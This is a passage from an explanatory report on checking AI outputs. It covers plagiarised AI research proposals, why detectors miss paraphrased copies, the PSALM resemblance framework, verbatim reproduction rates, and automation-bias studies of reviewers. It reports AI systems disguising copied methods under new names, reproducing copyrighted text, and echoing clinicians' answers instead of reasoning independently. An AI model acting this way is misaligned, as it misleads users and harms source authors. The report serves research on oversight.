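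The lower rows of the table help in judging the unconfirmed cases. Gupta and Pruthi contacted authors only about documents that started with a 4 or 5, so the six checked documents that ended with a 2 or 3 must have lost points after the authors replied. About a third of the answered accusations were therefore too strong. If the same were true of the six unanswered ones, the real share would be around 32%. With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed figure is wide, from about 14% to 37%.

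Five of the 14 showcase examples had confirmed scores of 4 or 5. One, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper step by step but used new names, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the proposal was plagiarised. Expert reviewers in Si's study, who did not suspect plagiarism, had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than proposals written by people. Gupta and Pruthi think the reviewers missed the copying because they were judging novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source. An organisation that wants a search for copying should therefore ask for one explicitly rather than expect a quality review to include it.

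Telling experts to presume that an output is copied may push them towards higher scores. The source authors' replies partly correct for this, although authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. The experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources, which would lower the scores.

The experts did not review human-written proposals under the same instruction, so the 24% doesn't show that AI borrows more than people do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the rate for current models could be higher or lower.

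The 24% figure is also not a rate of copyright infringement, which is a separate problem from plagiarism. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work or ideas as one's own, and universities and journals punish it whether or not it breaks the law. A proposal that describes an existing research method in entirely new words, without credit, is plagiarised but probably doesn't infringe copyright. Reprinting four pages of a paper and naming its authors isn't plagiarism, but it may well be infringement. A reviewer needs to know which problem the client cares about, because crediting the source fixes plagiarism but often doesn't fix infringement.

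### Why the detectors missed it

The system that produced the 36 proposals included a plagiarism detector. A language model wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, until it had collected 100 papers or finished ten rounds. It narrowed these to the ten most similar, compared each with the proposal, and discarded the proposal if any was substantially the same. The detector removed only about 1% of proposals, and the experts then found point-by-point copies among those that had passed.

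To find out where such detectors fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o deliberately plagiarise 480 papers by writing proposals that each skilfully paraphrased a single paper. They gave two language models different amounts of help in detecting the copying.

| What the detector had besides the proposal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
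| Only what it had learned in training | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so these percentages are detection rates, and the experiment could not measure how often original work would be wrongly flagged. GPT-4o's 32.7% is probably too high, since GPT-4o had written the proposals itself.

The models were good at recognising a copy when given the source, but much worse when they had to find it themselves. If they compared papers equally well in both conditions, the search found the right source about 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. And this was an easy test, because each proposal had only one source and Gupta and Pruthi had drawn the papers from a literature search that used the same index.

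They also tried two other tools on 36 of the proposals, and neither caught any. OpenScholar searches 45 million papers by meaning and keyword, and Turnitin is a commercial plagiarism checker widely used by universities. On the AI-written documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar suggested the true source once and Turnitin never did. Turnitin mainly compares wording, so a clean report does not rule out a reworded source. Its failure on text paraphrased to avoid detection is not evidence that it misses exact copies.

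These results suggest that experts should spend most of their time proposing candidate sources, and that software can help compare each candidate with the output. Newer models with better search tools may find more sources on their own, which an organisation can test by giving them outputs whose sources it already knows.

### Scoring resemblance under EU law

A paraphrased novel may not be free to use, though a paraphrased research method usually is. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built PSALM, a framework for measuring this looser kind of resemblance, in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. It compares a generated text with a known source and scores features that, in their reading, EU copyright law may protect.

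PSALM has ten evaluators. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, the sequence of scenes and the fictional world. Three look for signs of a lawful exception (parody, pastiche or quotation), and one estimates how much of the resemblance consists of stock elements.

Each evaluator breaks its subject into smaller questions. For narrative voice, a language model compares the two texts' point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters and four other features. It rates each comparison on a five-level scale, then weighs the ratings and assigns an overall score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Point of view and distance together make up about 45% of the weight, and how the narrator addresses the reader makes up about 5%. Scharrenberg and Sun set the weights by their own judgement, drawing on court decisions, legal commentary and literary theory, but did not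 calibrate them against infringement decisions labelled by experts.

PSALM was tested on 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, and each pair was run five times. The scores were off by an average of 0.037, and fewer than one in 20 missed by more than one level. Most mistakes were between neighbouring levels, such as calling a "very similar" pair "moderately similar". The scores for characters and pastiche were the least stable.

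An error of one level hardly matters when two texts are nearly identical or have nothing in common, but it matters a great deal in the middle of the scale, where lawyers also disagree. PSALM is therefore more useful for finding obvious resemblances than for deciding whether Pip's story is too close to the picture book.

Scharrenberg and Sun wrote the 50 pairs themselves to illustrate each level of their scale, so the accuracy figures measure only how consistently the language model applied their definitions. No copyright lawyer or court judged the pairs. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge this and call validation by legal experts the most pressing next step.

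There is some reason to expect disagreement. PSALM lets a high score on one feature make up for a low score on another, but a legal claim can fail because a single requirement is missing. A weighted total also does not settle the Court of Justice's question about recognisable creative elements. Style is another difficulty, because two authors can write in the same style without either copying the other's protected expression.

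One of their experiments is still a useful warning about exact-match filters. They trained a small Llama model on about 480 translated passages of old Dutch literature until it reproduced them almost perfectly, then applied a technique meant to make it forget some of the works. Exact matches with those works fell to zero, and average scores for style and content dropped from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.3, not far above the English model's scores before training. But some individual outputs still scored 0.8 or higher on characters or the fictional world, and a filter that looked only for identical text would have released them.

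PSALM needs someone to supply the source, so it can't replace the search for one. A reviewer without the software can still use its headings to list what two stories have in common.

### How often models copy in ordinary use

How much effort a search deserves depends partly on how often AI outputs contain copied text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as travel posts, essays and tutorials, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the chatbots' text fell within strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online.

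Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and many of these strings were common phrases. But people writing on comparable tasks overlapped much less, and the typical human text had no such string. The exception was film reviews, where a few people had plagiarised so heavily that the human average exceeded 7%. Overlap in AI-written news articles was nearly twice as high for events the models could have read about in training as for later events, which suggests that the models had memorised some text and were not just using journalists' stock phrases.

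Aerni and colleagues found that explanatory writing overlapped with web data at least three times as much as creative writing did, and that the overlap reached 27% in encyclopedia-style articles. A reviewer with an hour to check for copying would therefore do better to search for sources of the brochure's history of Gouda than of a comic poem. The study probably missed some copying, because its web data ended in March 2022 and the models date from 2024.

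Barmina and colleagues could check outputs against the complete training data because they used three models whose developers had published it. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more. With sentences close to the subjects of the training data, the share rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%. When they generated ten outputs from each of these closer prompts, 11% to 16% of the prompts produced at least one long match. Someone who asks for ten drafts and picks the best one should search that draft, even if a single draft seems unlikely to contain copied text.

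Many of the long matches were licence notices, Bible passages and other widely reproduced text, so they would rarely cause a dispute. The three models also had not been further trained as chatbots, and that training could raise or lower the rates.

Lawsuits have produced figures on how often commercial chatbots reproduce text. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) asks a New York court to decide several authors' claims without a trial. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* reports that an expert found 24 matching responses in 8.2 million Copilot conversations, and none for 202 of the 212 books at issue. In October, OpenAI told the same court that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment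 motion* (2026).

The rates differ mainly because the researchers and experts counted different things.

| Measured by | What counted as a match | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Aerni and colleagues | At least 100 characters found online | About 2.5% of texts |
| Aerni and colleagues | At least 1,000 characters found online | About 0.01% of texts |
| Barmina and colleagues | At least 50 tokens found in the training data | 0.4% to 2.8% of outputs |
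| The publishers' expert, in the Microsoft case | At least 16 words in common with news content | 0.7% of conversations |
| An expert cited by Microsoft | At least 30 words from one of 212 books | 0.0003% of conversations |
| OpenAI's expert | Verbatim reproduction | 0.0001% of conversations |

*Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the news figure as 59,545 conversations. This figure covers articles used to ground Copilot's answers, so much of the overlap probably came from pages the system had just retrieved, not from memory.

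Microsoft argues that its low rates are strong evidence because the conversations were chosen for mentioning the publishers' websites, which made them more likely to contain the publishers' text. That reasoning works for news but is less convincing for books, since people who mention a newspaper's website aren't especially likely to be asking about a novel. The 212 books are also a tiny fraction of everything a model might copy, so an output is more likely to match some protected work than one of these books.

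The Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs dispute the companies' account, arguing in a September motion that the models do reproduce their books to users. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the judge had not yet taken up the requests as of mid-November. He must mainly decide whether training on the works was fair use, so his ruling may not settle how often the models copy.

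These measurements all miss thorough paraphrases, such as the renamed research method or the story of the planted hole. Users can do little in their prompts to prevent long exact copies. Aerni and colleagues found that asking a model to be creative reduced the average overlap, but some answers still contained very long passages of existing text.

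## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Reviewers often miss errors they could find, even in text they have agreed to check. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending, and four of the drafts contained errors or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

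Automation bias may not explain all of these misses, because a doctor who left out a warning while editing a draft might also have left it out of a reply written from scratch. The simulation had no group of doctors writing replies without AI to compare against.

In real clinics, doctors and nurses ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health professionals in New York City used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in live trials, and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use. A clinician who ignores a draft can't accept its errors, but low use is weak evidence of careful checking. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and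 a busy doctor may reject a draft for its length without noticing that it is wrong.

### Doctors with training in AI

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in.

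Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors with partly wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with partly wrong ones.

The averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half the cases in the second group contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14-point gap came entirely from the other half, where the loss was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the rest, the loss among those who consulted it was around 40 points.

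Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the result measures the harm from errors in the AI's advice. It doesn't show whether doctors do better or worse with ChatGPT than without it. A doctor who accepts a few mistakes from a usually reliable model could still do better overall than without it.

Everyone in the trial had also taken the training, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it wasn't enough. Maxim Topaz, whose paper ended up with a fabricated reference, told Fortune (2026) that he too had known about hallucinations. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different safeguard on 72 doctors with AI training.

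### When the right answer is in plain view

Some of those doctors may not have known the correct diagnosis. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which ignorance is an unlikely cause. The researchers asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2.

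The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the mark came from a colleague or that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| The mark of 5 was | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Difference after adjustment |
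|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11, not statistically significant |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI. After adjustment, their correction was 0.30 smaller, or 22% less, than when the mark was labeled as human. The raw averages differ by only 14%.

Most of the remaining error occurred even when teachers thought a colleague, rather than an AI, had given the harsh mark. They ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, nearly half of the original 3-point error. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to the first number one sees "anchoring". No group graded the exercise without a suggested mark, so some of the distance may reflect teachers' own marking habits. But an organisation that replaced AI drafts with drafts by junior staff would probably still have much of the problem.

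The AI label made no detectable difference for the lenient mark, but the confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both groups together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found no such asymmetry. Its participants, who were not experts, followed AI advice in a simulated medical task equally often regardless of which type of error the AI made. They may not have cared much which type of error they made themselves. Teachers, by contrast, know what an unfair mark means to a student and, as Goulas and colleagues suggest, may also see strictness as a sign of competence.

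If reviewers elsewhere behave like the teachers, they will find it harder to overrule an AI tool that rejects good work than one that approves bad work. An art department that screened its illustrations with a tool that rejects good work would then lose some usable pictures without gaining much extra protection from lawsuits.

### Errors that require knowing the rules

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 Americans on an online research platform to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make. The screen also listed rules for a valid figure, including that it must cover the whole company and be in tonnes, not a percentage.

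| Planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A figure from the right table but for the wrong year or category of emissions | About 77% |
| A figure that breaks the rules for a valid answer | 31% |

Participants did even worse on one correct figure, which only 21% of them judged correctly. To recognise it as correct, they had to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

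Because of these differences, a reviewer's catch rate can fall even when the reviewer is just as careful. Suppose a batch contains 40 digit errors and 10 rule errors. At the rates in the table, the reviewer catches about 36 of the 50, or 72%. If a better model makes fewer digit errors, so that the next 50 errors are 10 digit errors and 40 rule errors, the same reviewer catches about 21, or 41%. An organisation that measured its catch rate on an old model's drafts should measure it again after switching models.

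The 31% can't be attributed entirely to AI, because the experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions. People who didn't understand the rules might have chosen the same wrong figures on their own. Specialists in emissions accounting would presumably do much better than the public on these tables, which is a good reason to match reviewers to the subject.

People's opinions of AI also predicted their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall than sceptics, though sceptics raised more false alarms. This is a correlation, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect performance, but the pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

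### Experts who resist the advice

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of AI decision support and found conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated recommendations. They think the studies disagree partly because the tasks differ, often lack any realistic context, and too rarely involve the system's intended users. They also note that experts rely less on an AI's explanation of a particular recommendation because they can often decide from the data alone.

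*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found only occasional automation bias among pathologists. The 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the help of an image-analysis system, which isn't generative AI. The researchers counted automation bias only when faulty advice overturned a correct first estimate. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

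The 7% isn't comparable to the two-thirds of faulty drafts that doctors missed in Biro's simulation. It excludes every case in which the pathologist was wrong to begin with, whereas Biro and colleagues counted every uncorrected error, even if the doctor would have made the same one alone. The pathologists had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

A standard measure shows how far someone moves towards advice. If I is the initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, the weight of advice is:

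w = (F − I) / (A − I)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, is given 60% by the AI and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's figure, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression model instead of this formula, and found that the AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's own first estimate. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, and the AI did improve the pathologists' overall performance. But a pathologist who always moves halfway to the AI's figure will do so even when that figure is wrong.

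Experienced tutors were less willing than the public to take an AI's advice, but their reluctance didn't make them more accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI system that was right 80% of the time gave its verdict on some of the items. The table shows how often people answered wrongly with and without the AI's verdict.

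| | Tutors, no AI verdict | Tutors, AI verdict | Public, no AI verdict | Public, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Items the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |

Bad advice raised the tutors' errors by about 14 points and the public's by about 22. Good advice lowered the tutors' errors by about 4 points and the public's by about 9. Because the AI was usually right, the public gained more from it overall. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, it would increase the public's errors when it was right less than about 71% of the time, and the tutors' errors when it was right less than about 76% of the time.

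The tutors are poor stand-ins for senior professionals. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better at the task than the public. They judged as independently as experts but had no measurable advantage in knowledge, so they often overruled the AI when it was right.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found a similar reluctance among doctors. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection and asked for a diagnosis and treatment. The doctors could then revise their answers after seeing new evidence, which was an AI prediction for some and a urine dipstick test result for others. The two were equally accurate, but the doctors changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI. About a third of them largely ignored it.

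The doctors also treated the AI's prediction and another signal that added no information as separate evidence. Any fact-checker could make this mistake, for example by counting a chatbot's Gouda figure and the website it came from as two confirmations. Huang and colleagues found that errors of this kind led the doctors to prescribe more antibiotics when they had the AI signal, so scepticism about AI did not guarantee better decisions.

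The trade publication Medical Economics reports that people distrust and override algorithms in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Biro's doctors, however, missed two-thirds of faulty drafts. The difference in tasks may explain this, since the Danish doctors were weighing a prediction against their own opinion, while Biro's doctors were editing finished text. Someone who is sceptical of a prediction may still leave a plausible paragraph alone.

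### Comparing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong outputs. Each implies a change that would reduce the errors, and some experiments tested that change.

| Possible reason | Change that should help if it is right | Who tested something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting saves effort | Make flagging an error as easy as accepting it | Beck and colleagues |
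| Reviewers trust the source | Change the label and keep the output the same | Goulas and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Fluent text persuades | Remove the written reasons and keep the verdict | Chen and colleagues |
| Reviewers lack knowledge | Show them which answers are correct | Goulas and colleagues |
| Reviewers overrate their own judgement | Correct their confidence | Agarwal and colleagues, by calculation |

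In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the people checking emissions figures had to enter the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures and missed more errors than people who only had to click "incorrect", as we would expect if reviewers accept wrong outputs to save effort. But they also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the study found no difference after adjustment. The extra work made people more reluctant to flag figures, but it didn't make their judgments less accurate overall. That reluctance is still a problem when reviewing a table of drug doses, where a missed error can do more harm than a false alarm.

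Offering the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus, more than a third of the £1.95 fee, had no clear effect on accuracy. Participants may have thought they had little chance of winning it, or they may already have been doing their best. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so a bad first impression of the AI didn't make people more cautious.

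When rushed, the pathologists relied more on the AI and made larger errors, but they did not abandon correct estimates because of faulty advice any more often. Time pressure therefore seems to worsen the problem but not to be its only cause.

Workplaces also differ from experiments in whether anyone notices a missed error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Participants in an experiment know that someone will score their answers, so experiments may underestimate how much checking people skip when no one is looking at their work.

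**Trust in the source.** The studies of teachers and Danish doctors are the cleanest tests of trust, because the researchers changed only where the advice supposedly came from. Teachers deferred more to a harsh mark from AI than to the same mark from a colleague, while doctors gave AI less weight than a dipstick. What AI was compared with probably affected the results, since teachers know that colleagues can mark carelessly, while doctors have used dipsticks for years and know what to expect from them.

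Reviewers can also trust a particular AI verdict without having a good opinion of AI in general. The Greek teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade students at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, yet they left more of its harsh error in place. In the emissions task, however, people's general attitudes toward AI predicted their misses.

Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers how they perceived whoever had given the mark. Their analysis attributes 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. The analysis is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human in both situations. Because the teachers answered after grading, some may have been justifying a mark they had already given. The experiment is good evidence that the label changed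 the marks, but much weaker evidence of why it did.

Language models can defend a wrong answer in well-written prose, which can make reviewers more likely to accept it. Chen and colleagues asked tutors and members of the public to judge some items with only the AI's verdict and others with the verdict and written reasons. On items the AI got wrong, the reasons raised the tutors' error rate from 66% to 75% and the public's from about 76% to 80%. Highlighting the relevant words in the text, without written reasons, had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

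This result also counts against the idea that people follow AI only to save effort. Tutors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on an item when the AI gave only a verdict and 10.3 seconds when it also gave reasons. They followed more of the bad advice when it came with reasons, so reading an argument for an answer evidently isn't the same as checking it.

The written reasons added arguments as well as fluent prose, so this test still doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. A better test would give reviewers the same false claim in fluent and clumsy wording.

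Reviewers may also accept a fluent but wrong argument because they lack the time to disprove it. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), graders marked AI-written solutions without knowing that AI had produced them. They later said that misleading claims were a major difficulty. They had to disprove a wrong but plausible argument to reject it, and they said this was much slower and more demanding than verifying a correct one. This comparison rests on the graders' recollections rather than measured times. If they are right, a reviewer who spends the same few minutes on every output will give the bad ones too little time.

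Reviewers' lack of knowledge accounts for a large share of the errors in some of these studies. Without AI advice, the tutors were wrong on 52% of the items that the AI misjudged. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised this to 66%, so only about a fifth of their errors on those items can be attributed to the AI. A researcher who saw only the 66% figure would have greatly overestimated how much the tutors deferred to the AI.

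Reviewers do much better when they know what an output should contain. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a transcript can often remember the conversation or replay it. The paper also reports that omissions are harder to spot.

But a subject expert who has every fact needed to reject an output may still accept it. The Greek teachers, for example, had the answers in front of them. In the earlier experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images by whether they contained more dark or light cells. The task was so easy that they made almost no errors on most images. When a biased AI gave wrong advice on one type of image, people who saw the advice made more errors on that type than people who didn't.

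Overconfidence can lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs if they feel certain and stop looking too soon. It should mainly cause false alarms, though, because people who overrate their own judgement tend to reject good advice. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that overconfidence reduced their fact-checkers' accuracy far more than distrust of the AI did.

The pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, as did those with more experience. But those who were more confident while working with the AI relied on it more. Some of that confidence may have come from the AI, since people often feel surer when a second source agrees with them. A reviewer's certainty after reading a draft is therefore a poor reason to skip the check, and a judgement written down before seeing the draft is more informative.

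### Misses when the fault is copying

These experiments all tested accuracy, so they offer only indirect evidence about infringement. Reviewers checking for copying usually have no verdict to defer to, and most misses probably happen because they have never seen the source.

A matching tool changes this by giving the lawyer an answer. Suppose the tool reports "no match" for the cheese shop's mouse, and an illustrator then shows the lawyer her picture book. Like the Greek teachers, the lawyer now has the evidence to overrule the software. If lawyers react as those teachers did, some will still stay too close to the software's answer.

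## Organising the review so that errors are caught

Warning reviewers about automation bias doesn't stop them from accepting wrong outputs. An organisation can more easily control who reviews each output, what reviewers see before they judge it, what they search for and what happens when they object. Researchers have tested several of these choices, and most of the gains were modest.

### Choosing the reviewer

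Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more for catching errors than familiarity with AI. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks that participants could run. Advanced programmers found and fixed 57% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

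Even experienced reviewers need protection from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%.

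A reviewer can also be an expert in the wrong subject. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An AI judge caught the mistake. Review forms should therefore let reviewers mark a claim as "outside my field", so that it goes to someone else instead of being approved by default.

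### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who saw an AI system's findings from the start were more likely to anchor on them, although they hardly did so for life-threatening conditions.

Dong and colleagues had their 12 experts rate every video alone before seeing the AI judge's scores. The researchers had secretly replaced some of those scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They missed most of the errors but rarely moved their own ratings towards them, doing so in only about 11 of the 312 ratings on those items. No group saw the AI's scores first, so we can't tell how much of this resistance was due to the experts rating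 the videos first.

This result suggests that the review form should record the reviewer's first answer as well as whether they accept the AI's. Otherwise, the organisation loses the independent judgement of everyone who fails to object. Software can then compare the reviewer's first answer with the AI's and hold the output whenever they differ.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer can make reviewers less accurate when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the outset or after giving their own diagnosis. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6 points). Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. But on the final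 diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who judged first scored about 9 points lower than those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so doctors who kept their own answers often kept worse ones. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show which order helps doctors catch more of them.

In the judge-first group, the AI also received the doctors' answers and tended to repeat them. Its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not received them, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence in models from several companies. Reviewers should therefore keep their notes out of the prompt until the model has answered, because its agreement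 is otherwise weak evidence that they are right.

Reviewers can write down their own answers first for the few claims that matter most, though nobody can draft a whole legal brief before reviewing one. The economist could write down what she knows about Gouda's share of world cheese consumption before opening the brochure. An illustrator could list the picture books that a winking mouse in an apron brings to mind before running an image search.

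### Confirmation bias during research

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may research it thoroughly and still become more convinced of an error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the AI was usually right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

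Doing their own research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people counted any confirmed detail in the AI's argument as support for its conclusion, which is a form of confirmation bias. The freelancers who had only the AI's answer and their own research finished with 74% correct. Ten people who researched the same questions without AI got 73%, although that group is too small for a firm comparison.

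Showing reviewers the case for both answers may help. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned an older chatbot about similar problems, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for each side. That half was not significantly more accurate overall, but did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. A reviewer can do something similar by searching for evidence against each important claim as well as for it. The economist would look up "most eaten cheese in the world" instead of "Gouda 50 to 60 percent".

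### Traffic lights on the AI's advice

Qazi and colleagues, who ran the earlier trial of doctors with AI training, also tested a way of warning reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put clinically significant errors into the advice for three cases and randomly assigned the doctors to see the advice either alone or with two cues.

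One cue was a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the rating and the light came from the average confidence of three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

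Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be small or substantial. The graders didn't know which group each doctor was in. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that wrong advice lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points. But the 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and faulty advice. If the cues helped only with the three faulty recommendations, the gain on those was about 15 points.

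Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. This matters for cost, since an organisation can write an accuracy notice once but has to pay for three model ratings on every output. The doctors also saw only six cases in one session. They might start to ignore the colour after months of seeing red lights on sound advice.

The lights may also be less accurate in ordinary use. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice with mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, the model would be rating its own mistakes, and it may well rate them highly. Other models that learned from the same unreliable websites could agree with it.

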